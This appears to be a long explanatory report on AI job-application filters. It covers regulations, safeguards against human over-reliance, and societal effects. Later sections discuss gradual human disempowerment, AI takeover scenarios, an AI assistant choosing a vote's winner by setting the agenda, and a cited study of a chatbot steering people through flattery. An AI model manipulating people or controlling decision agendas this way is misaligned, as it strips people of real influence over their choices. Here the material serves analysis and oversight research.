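| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" with significant effects | Probably | Meet an exception, explain the logic, offer human intervention |
| EU AI Act | A system intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with an exception for some older systems | Vendor meets safety requirements; employer informs people and assigns oversight |
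| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision making | Probably; compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Notify applicants, answer requests, assess risks |
| California civil-rights rules | A process that makes or "facilitates" employment decisions | Yes | Avoid discrimination, keep records |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Output that "materially influences" a consequential decision | Yes, from 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it | Notify people, keep records, offer human review |
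| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output that "substantially assists or replaces" discretion | Yes | Annual bias audit, public summary, notice |
| US federal discrimination law | A selection method that disadvantages a protected group | Yes | Justify the method or change it |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A consumer report for use in hiring | Disputed in the Eightfold case | Disclose the report, provide a copy, correct errors |
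| Canada's federal directive | Technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Only if a federal department uses the filter | Publish an impact assessment; further duties depend on the level |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably | Inform people, let them contest, offer human intervention |

Most of these laws cover the filter because it removes people without anyone reading their applications. Suppose the firm replaced it with a ranking of all 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter glanced at everyone but rarely chose anybody below number 60. The EU AI Act and Colorado's law would still apply, but the firm could argue that California's privacy rules and the UK's test no longer applied, even if the same people got interviews.

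Businesses object to broad triggers because ordinary software also influences decisions. A spreadsheet that adds up interview marks facilitates hiring, and a search box affects which CVs appear first. If each of these required a notice and a risk assessment, employers would spend a lot of time on harmless tools and applicants would learn to ignore the notices. California's final privacy rules exclude tools such as spreadsheets and databases, as long as they don't replace human decision making. The projected 83% saving suggests that the definition was expensive, but the estimate covers only costs to businesses, not what applicants lost.

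Narrow triggers have the opposite problem, since an employer may be able to avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 940 rejections could confirm them all in just over two and a half hours. California requires the reviewer to analyse the output and other relevant information, so ten seconds shouldn't be enough. But a regulator looking at the records would see only that a trained employee with the right authority had confirmed every rejection. A seeded-error test could show whether that employee was checking the rejections.

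One advantage of narrow triggers is that they reward employers for involving people. If the firm had someone read the 940 applications properly, it could avoid some duties in California and the UK, and the applicants would get better consideration. Under the EU AI Act, this review would not change the filter's classification, so the Act has to require human oversight directly.

Widening the trigger is easier to defend when the duties are light or increase with the stakes. Canada's duties increase with the stakes across four levels. Colorado's experience also suggests this. The state repealed a law with a wide trigger and heavy duties, then passed one that requires less but still covers tools that merely influence a decision. Telling 940 people that software screened them, and letting them ask for a person to look again, takes little work if few of them ask. Requiring an annual audit of every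 spreadsheet would be much harder to justify.

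## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

A law may require the firm to have someone oversee its AI filter, but the firm still has to work out which faults that person could fix. Rereading the manager's 12 profiles won't recover any of the 940 rejected applications, and letting more applications through the filter won't correct a profile that makes a candidate look better than they are. The firm should therefore choose a safeguard that addresses the fault the tests found.

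### Recovering people the filter removed

The easiest fix is to correct a bad criterion. If most of the suitable people among the 940 lack the database experience that the chatbot made a requirement, the firm can delete the requirement and rerun the filter. Reading more applications makes more sense when the mistakes have no obvious common cause.

One option is to read a random sample of the rejected applications for every vacancy and send the suitable ones to the recruiter. Reading 100 applications at three minutes each takes five hours. The firm's first sample of 100 contained four suitable people, so finding each one took 75 minutes on average. Adding them to the 45 suitable people the filter passed raises recall from 45% to 49%. A more careful reading, at five minutes per application, would take over eight hours.

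Finding those four people may not be worth five hours of the firm's time. It already has 45 suitable applicants for one job, and if the four are about as good as the others, the chance that one of them gets it is about 8%. Finding them would matter far more if the filter had passed only three suitable people for a post that is hard to fill. The firm can also use the sample to check how well the filter is working, and a smaller sample is enough for that. Reading 20 rejected applications takes an hour per vacancy, and over 15 vacancies the firm would read 300 applications.

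A lower cut-off sends the recruiter the applicants who just missed. If the filter's scores track suitability at all, these 100 people will include a larger number of suitable applicants than a random 100 would. But a lower cut-off still leaves out anyone whom the filter scored near the bottom for a bad reason, so the firm still needs random samples. The recruiter also needs more time. If she has to read 160 applications in the three hours she had for 60, she will have just over a minute for each.

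The firm could also run a second filter and keep every applicant that either filter passes. Joos and colleagues found that a similar rule missed very few relevant research papers but left people with about twice as many to read. Suppose the second filter also passes 60 applicants, 45 of them suitable, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. It would then add about 40 applicants, 25 of them suitable.

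| Safeguard | Extra applications to read | Time at three minutes each | Suitable people recovered | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the rejected | 100 | 5 hours | 4 | 49% |
| Lower cut-off, if 15 of the next 100 are suitable | 100 | 5 hours | 15 | 60% |
| Second filter with unrelated mistakes | 40 | 2 hours | 25 | 70% |
| Second filter with the same mistakes | 0 | None | 0 | 45% |

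Real filters will fall somewhere between the last two rows. Two vendors may build on the same language model, and different models can share a preference. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that most of the models they tested preferred AI-written résumés. Before paying for a second filter, the firm can run it on the suitable people already found in its samples and count how many it lets through.

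People can also save time by judging only what the AI judges badly. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,408 conference papers, using ten aspects such as originality and clarity. They predicted each paper's average review score from AI assessments of all ten aspects plus human assessments of only three. This was almost as accurate as using human assessments of all ten. Human assessments helped most on aspects where human opinions varied in ways that the AI missed and that affected the score. They add little if the AI marks every paper too generously by the same amount, because it still ranks the papers correctly.

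The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because a language model extracted the human assessments from published reviews. The idea still suits the firm, where a colleague rereading rejected applications could rely on the filter to check years of experience and judge only, say, whether the applicant can explain an analysis clearly.

### Making summaries easier to check

A profile can link each claim to the passage it came from, so that the manager can check a claim such as "led a team of five" in seconds. Checking three claims in each of the 12 profiles at 30 seconds per claim would take 18 minutes. Small differences in effort seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when this took extra effort. This is only indirect evidence that links help, and a fact that the profile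 left out would have no link.

Building a summary section by section is meant to prevent such omissions. Alessa and colleagues compared 18 remedies in the San Diego study, including this one, some for summaries and some for factual questions. The model summarised the beginning, middle and end of each text separately, giving each about a third of the summary. The next table shows how this and four other remedies affected one model's summaries of product reviews. Coverage measures how closely the summary resembles the three parts of the original on average, and higher is better.

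| Remedy | Coverage | Summaries that favoured the beginning | Summaries that changed the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each part separately | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Tell the model to avoid bias and omissions | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |
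| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |

All five remedies improved coverage but also made the model favour the beginning of the text more often. The largest improvement in tone was 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in 1,000, which could easily be noise. The figures for this model therefore don't support Alessa and colleagues' conclusion that separate summaries showed promise against changes in tone and emphasis. It was a small model from 2024, and a current one may respond differently. The firm should try the method on old applications first, because a profile that favours the beginning gives extra weight to an applicant's opening paragraph.

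Another option is to have two different models profile each candidate, and to check the application wherever the profiles disagree. This doubles the manager's reading, and agreement between the profiles is weak evidence that they are right. The San Diego models all tended to turn positive product reviews neutral, so two profiles could both undersell the same candidate.

A label saying that AI wrote the profile costs almost nothing, but its effects are hard to predict. In the car-sales experiment by Choi and colleagues, an AI label on a balanced summary raised appointments but cut purchases, while a label on a summary that listed only strengths did the opposite. Choi and colleagues say disclosure can "backfire", but they measured sales, and a buyer who decided against a $62,000 car because of a real weakness may have chosen well. The firm may have to label its profiles anyway, but a label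 doesn't identify which claim the manager should doubt.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If the recruiter defers too much to match scores, the firm can hide each score until she has written down her criteria and a provisional yes or no. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for designs that make people think before they can accept advice. The recruiter would have to open all 60 applications instead of 35, and reading them carefully would take five hours instead of three.

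The best-known evidence comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked people recruited online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to request it.

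| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing undid almost half of the damage from wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, participants used the AI slightly less when it was right, which offset most of the gain. The benefit on wrong suggestions went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

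Newer studies are less encouraging about making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who made their own estimates from tissue samples and later saw an AI system's figures. In their final answers, they gave the AI's figure about half the weight, whether it would improve or worsen their estimate, and they gave it more under time pressure. The experts evidently didn't adjust much for whether the AI was right, though averaging two opinions is sensible if both are equally good.

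*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that making participants write their own response first did not protect them from the AI's errors, and that they relied on the AI more in tasks without this step. The paper suggests that participants found the step tiring and welcomed the chance to skip it. A firm that hides scores for only a third of applications should therefore check whether the recruiter becomes less careful with the rest.

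Requiring people to give reasons before accepting advice has not worked reliably either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance through flattery. People with no protection followed its steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings shown at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. People who also had to type a response to the warning did not do detectably better than those with no protection. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

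Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some containing errors. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than people who answered "what if" questions but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. However, an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumptions questions to lower accuracy than no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is a good reason not to choose a safeguard based on user preference.

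Changing the form of the advice may work better than adding a step. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. When a biased AI system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations changed how much evidence both experts and novices required before saying yes, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The firm could replace the score of 87 with a note such as "describes two forecasting projects; no licence mentioned".

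Incentives can help too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice and improved their answers. Many laboratory participants have little reason to try hard, so experiments may exaggerate how much professionals defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs, and three other studies of this kind found only weak signs of it. The firm should measure how much its own recruiter defers to the AI before adding two hours to her work.

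### Popular remedies with weaker evidence

Organisations often respond to an AI mistake by adding another reviewer at the end. In the expense-claims example, the accountant caught 25% of the planted errors. A second accountant with the same catch rate would raise that to 44% if the two missed errors independently. The real figure would probably be lower, because both see the same AI recommendation and each may assume the other has checked it. The second accountant could also overturn correct recommendations that the first had accepted.

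Choosing a more experienced reviewer solves only part of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. After ten correct suggestions that built trust, the system gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 test cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

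General training about AI or bias has a mixed record. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI in hiring were not detectably better protected from biased recommendations. The researchers also tried an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people pair concepts, such as racial groups and words about social status. Some participants took it before screening résumés and others afterwards.

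Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by up to 13%. For high-status jobs, this meant choosing more Black or Hispanic candidates. But when people compared White and Asian candidates for low-status jobs, it meant choosing fewer Asian candidates, which is not obviously fairer. The overall pattern was statistically significant, though none of the individual comparisons were. Wilson and colleagues also reported no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI, so the test has not been shown to reduce deference.

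Training in how to avoid errors of judgement has produced similarly uneven results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial where such training helped mental health professionals make more accurate diagnoses, and another study where it did not reduce medical students' errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI. Training that uses the system's own mistakes seems more promising than a general course, but the firm would have to test it.

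A warning that AI can be wrong or biased is cheaper than a course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested one on people classifying images of invented tissue samples. In one experiment, the warning roughly halved errors on the cases where the AI was wrong. In the next experiment, the error rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning may have had a lasting benefit, since warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones after the AI was switched off.

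Explanations, another popular safeguard, can raise trust without raising accuracy. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly affect the performance of people working with AI. According to *Who Does What?*, Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate language models were.

Some explanations help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions, and Wilson and colleagues cite research that found explanations more valuable for difficult tasks. An explanation is probably most useful when it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a link to the paragraph about a forecasting project makes checking easier in a way that the phrase "strong analytical background" doesn't.

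### When to leave a filter alone

Another human step may make the process worse if the filter already finds more suitable people than any realistic alternative, treats groups similarly and applies criteria that the manager approved. Suppose an improved filter lets through 90% of suitable applicants, and the firm adds a screener who recognises 80% of the suitable people she sees and rejects the rest. Only 72% of suitable applicants would then reach the next stage. It would be safer to let the screener restore applicants but not reject them, because she could not then reduce the share of suitable people who get through.

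People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A safeguard that makes people more suspicious of all advice could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

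Written cases leave out much of what happens with a real patient, so the trial does not show that hospitals should remove doctors. Screening applications is closer to the trial's task, since people and software read the same documents. But the trial had a standard for scoring diagnoses, while a hiring filter may very accurately select people who match the wrong criteria.

An extra human step can also bring back human bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' own study chose almost evenly between racial groups when they had no AI advice. The firm therefore can't assume that its recruiter is either more or less biased than the filter, and should test both on the same applications.

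If the firm leaves the filter alone, it still needs to read a small random sample of rejected applications and repeat the tests after updates. It must also keep any access to human review that the law requires.

### A before-and-after test

The firm should test each safeguard separately, or it won't know which one worked. Before starting, it should write down how much improvement would justify the cost and what result would make it stop.

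| Fault | Safeguard | What to compare | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes suitable people | Corrected criteria, a lower cut-off or a second filter | Number of suitable people passed, judged blind | Less time for each application, or lower recall for one group |
| Profiles mislead the manager | Source links or section-by-section profiles | How often the manager picks candidates whom careful readers of the full applications prefer | New omissions or slower decisions |
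| The recruiter follows wrong scores | A first view before seeing the score | Accuracy when the score is right and when it is wrong | Rejecting good advice, or less care on other applications |

A change to the filter is the easiest to test, because the firm can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 applications. Suppose the version without the database requirement also passes 60 people, but 18 of them are people the old version removed. A colleague only has to read the 18 newly passed and the 18 newly removed applications, without knowing which are which. At five minutes each, that takes three hours. If 14 of the newly passed people are suitable and six of the newly removed are, the new version passes eight more suitable people than the old one, which raises recall from 45% to 53%.

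Testing a change to people's work is harder because applicants and workloads differ from month to month. Where possible, the firm should use old cases and randomly decide which ones each person judges with the safeguard. The recorded first views also help. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that they separate the AI's effect from what people would have chosen anyway. The firm still needs some cases where people see the AI output immediately, as they did before the change.

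In the earlier example, managers chose the better candidate 90% of the time when the AI was right and 50% when it was wrong. Suppose a first view changes these figures to 86% and 65%. The safeguard then costs 4 points when the AI is right and gains 15 when it is wrong. It improves accuracy overall only if:

15 × (1 − *a*) > 4 × *a*

Here *a* is how often the AI is right. The safeguard helps if *a* is below about 79%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the safeguard raises accuracy from 74% to 77.6%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the safeguard lowers accuracy from 86% to 83.9%, and it would also take up more of the managers' time.

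Detecting the improvement from 50% to 65% with the usual 80% power would take about 170 decisions with the safeguard and 170 without it, all on cases where the AI is wrong. A small firm may have to accept a less precise estimate or run the test jointly with other employers that use the same software. It should also repeat the test after a few months, because people may start typing "yes" as their first view without opening the application. If the benefit has disappeared by then, the firm can drop the step to save time.

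## Tracking the shift across institutions and over time

The firm had a good reason to keep its AI filter, which finds 45% of the suitable applicants, while the old practice of reading the first 200 applications found about 20%. Suppose nine other firms in the same trade make the same comparison and install the same filter with the same criteria, and the same people apply to all ten firms.

Under the old practice, a suitable applicant had a 20% chance of being read at each firm. If applications arrived in a different order at each firm, a suitable applicant had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being read by at least one of the ten. With the shared filter, the same 45% of suitable applicants get through at all ten firms. Each firm now sees more than twice as many suitable people as before, but the share seen by at least one firm has fallen from 89% to 45%. No firm chose this result, and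 a test inside a single firm would not reveal it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers fear a similar effect across whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that these systems serve people fairly well at present, and give two explanations. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. They think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without human work.

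If AI takes over more of the work and thinking, the dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which have less need to keep their citizens productive or content. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI profits might be in a similar position.

Each step in this shift can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster competitor. Employers and students have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to use AI.

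Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could easily correct problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to people who have lost their wages. Those people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state, which used to depend on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend some of those profits on lobbying.

In the milder version of this future, people become richer but have less say. Politicians still pass laws, but they rely on AI to advise them on which ones to pass and how to write them. In the more extreme version, people can no longer meet their basic needs. The milder version is close to the manager's position in the invented firm, repeated in thousands of offices. The extreme version requires much more, including AI that can run most of an economy. Kulveit and colleagues support it with mechanisms and historical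 parallels, not measurements.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that does exactly what people intend can still narrow their options, because its recommendations influence what they intend next. In their simulations, an AI system drastically changed the values of simple learning agents even when its influence was a tenth or a hundredth as strong as other influences. Simulated agents provide weak evidence about people, but the experiments with writing assistants also found that suggestions can change people's opinions.

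### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that arguments like this leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In such scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But past technologies provoked political conflict, and people sometimes changed course.

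Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Likewise, fear of losing control to AI could produce strikes, bans or new political movements long before anyone had lost control. An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), similarly describes handing decisions to AI as a collective human choice rather than something inevitable.

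Hiring law offers some evidence for both sides. The lawsuit against Workday and the EU's rules for hiring software are the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind. But California narrowed its rules to save businesses money, and after industry criticism, Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect. Kulveit and colleagues would expect economic interests to weaken political checks in this way. They do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and conclude that pressure on every system at once would make this hard.

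Jedlička's objection seems strongest for changes that people can see, such as mass layoffs. It is weaker for AI filters, because people seldom organise against something they don't know about. Each of the 940 rejected applicants knows only that one firm turned them down.

Another difficulty is that losing influence over a task is not always bad. Most drivers, for example, are happy to let software choose the route. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Without an answer, we can't tell from a graph of rising AI use whether the change is good or bad.

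### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure the shift. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle the decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would leave it unable to do so.

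They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. On a panel of five people that decides by majority, any three people form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions, and each person belongs to six.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI can erode people's power:

- *Disenfranchisement* leaves fewer people in the decision.
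- *Enfranchisement* gives AI systems decision-making power of their own.
- *Agenda control* lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide, as the school officials did in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

The next table applies each pathway to the panel.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | People in each | Coalitions that include the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority vote | 10 | 3 | None |
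| Two people lose their seats | 3 | 2 | None |
| An AI system gets a sixth vote, with four votes needed to win | 15 | 3 or 4 | 10 |
| An AI system must pass each option before the five people vote | 10 | 3 | All 10 |

In the last arrangement, every coalition that can approve an option must include the AI system, so even a unanimous panel can't adopt an option the system has removed. The system can also block an option alone, which would otherwise take three people. If it merely had a sixth vote, any four people could outvote it. Counting only the people would miss this change, because approval still takes three of them.

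However, an AI system can belong to every coalition without influencing the panel's decisions. A program that rejects proposals with a missing signature would also belong to all ten, but it would not run the panel. The AI system's position matters only if it removes options that the panel would have wanted, and checking this requires a sample of the removed options.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

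An AI system can also control an agenda without removing any options. Suppose three council members must choose among a clinic, a library and a park.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Member 2 | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Member 3 | Park | Clinic | Library |

Members 1 and 3 prefer the clinic to the library. Members 1 and 2 prefer the library to the park, and members 2 and 3 prefer the park to the clinic. Every option therefore loses to one of the others.

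The council votes on two options, and the winner then faces the third. The clinic beats the library, the library beats the park, and the park beats the clinic, so the last option to enter always wins. If the clinic faces the library first, for example, the clinic wins but then loses to the park. An AI assistant that sets the order of votes can therefore choose the result. Members who anticipate this can vote tactically, but the winner still depends on the order.

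Such cycles need not be common. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur in one of every 18 cases on average. In the other cases, one option beats both others and wins whatever order the votes are taken in, as long as members vote for what they prefer.

A simple count of coalitions would not reveal this kind of control, because any two members can still win any vote, whatever the order of the votes and whoever chose it. So anyone using Moon and Boudreaux's metrics should also record who set the agenda.

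### The end state and the limits of the model

The mathematical end point of the erosion, according to Moon and Boudreaux, is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says people might not be able to recover from it because the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

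The end point is a feature of the model, not a forecast, and counting coalitions isn't enough to show that an institution has reached it. A five-person committee that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, consisting of all five members, yet each of them has a veto. The invented firm also had only one before it bought any software, because every hire needed both the recruiter and the manager. Who is in the coalition matters more than the count, because the metric is alarming only when a coalition that is small or made up mostly of AI systems controls many kinds of decision.

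The approach also assumes that an analyst can list the members of a group and say whose agreement settles a decision. This is easy for a panel with written rules, but much harder for a manager who is free to ignore an AI ranking and almost never does. The manager formally decides alone, but judging by behaviour, the AI system might count as a member of the coalition or even as the whole of it. A choice-shift experiment would help, but it gives a percentage and coalition membership is yes or no, so someone still has to choose a cutoff.

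Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to many kinds of decisions, but neither RAND's summary of the work nor the interview reports results from a real institution. For now, the metrics are best treated as a proposal for what to record.

### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision making, alongside existing tests of capability and safety. Policymakers should consider a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Organisations should track the make-up of these coalitions over time and check whether they could return decisions to people if they had to.

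The proposed minimum has a weakness when AI controls the agenda. The panel in the last row of the first table would satisfy a rule that every coalition must include at least three people. A better rule for that panel would require at least one coalition without the AI system, for example by letting any three members bring back an option the system removed. Members would also need to see the list of removed options.

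In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory at an earlier stage. They propose giving the public a say while developers choose a system's training data and objectives. This could help with criteria that nobody at the firm wrote, but the paper offers a framework and does not report testing a procedure.

Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision making. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one AI system handles. The last two measures seem more useful than override rates, because a low override rate could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the system is reliable.

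Checking whether people could make these decisions without AI again is perhaps the most practical recommendation, because a firm can start by asking its recruiter to fill one vacancy without AI. The skills people would need may also depend on what everyone else does. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to decide well. In the model, people add to the shared knowledge when they put effort into learning. Good AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so each person benefits from the advice while the shared knowledge shrinks.

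According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI agents do more harm than good. The model has a tipping point because shared knowledge takes constant effort to maintain. The model shows that the worry is coherent, but not how close any profession is to that point. For recruiters, the equivalent would be a profession where nobody had read a full pile of applications for ten years.

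### When many employers use one filter

The risk that every employer rejects the same person depends on how many different filters they use, not on the number of employers. Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants, and different filters decide independently.

| Different filters among the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject the same person |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
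| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Researchers call a market that relies on one or a few similar systems an *algorithmic monoculture*. It arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own system, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes. Different products can also share parts, such as training data or an underlying language model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that the more parts systems share, the more often they reject the same people.

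The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to identify applicants who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

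Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If ten filters had each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 0.02% would have been rejected by all ten. The 4% rate is closer to what three or four independent filters would produce. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied widely between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would predict.

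The vendor Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of them at one company could expect the same result at the others that used it. Even separate models often relied on the same games. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications throughout that period.

Rejection everywhere could also be fair, since ten careful recruiters working independently might all turn down the same unsuitable person. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would have happened if everyone had applied for every position. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, so nobody was unsuitable for every position by the company's own standards. But under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, applicants would have needed to submit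 25 applications each for the rate of rejection everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers also looked at an earlier study in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the pattern at pymetrics is unusual. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the invented applicants probably differed less in ability than real ones do.

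The data contain recommendations, not final hires, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected everyone pymetrics did not recommend. That is plausible because the positions attracted 2,404 applications on average. The records end in 2022 and come from game-based assessments, so they don't show how often today's language models reject the same people when different employers give the models different instructions.

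The study also shows that national averages can hide disparities in how AI filters treat applicants for particular positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data showed a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

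### Whether a shared filter leaves anyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. If there are three candidates and two jobs, one candidate will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or two. And a candidate rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all, because once the first employer has hired its favourite, the second can hire the runner-up.

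Their argument applies to the ten firms in the opening example. With the shared filter, the proportion of suitable applicants seen by anyone fell from 89% to 45%, but the ten firms still hired ten people. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that having a person read an application helps the applicant much if they don't get the job.

They are right that a shared filter need not increase unemployment, but it also matters who is unemployed and for how long. If the same filter is used again next year, the same people are likely to miss out again, and five years of unemployment for one person is probably worse than one year for each of five people. The filter also gives whoever wrote its criteria influence over ten firms at once. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) makes this point about AI agents generally: a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used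 to make.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that employers lose information. Different filters make different mistakes, so together they can find good candidates that any one would miss. A shared filter may also keep choosing familiar kinds of people, so employers never learn how others would do. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg had established part of this in earlier work. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they showed that firms with a common algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. In another model described there, sharing an algorithm can hurt firms but make applicants better off on average.

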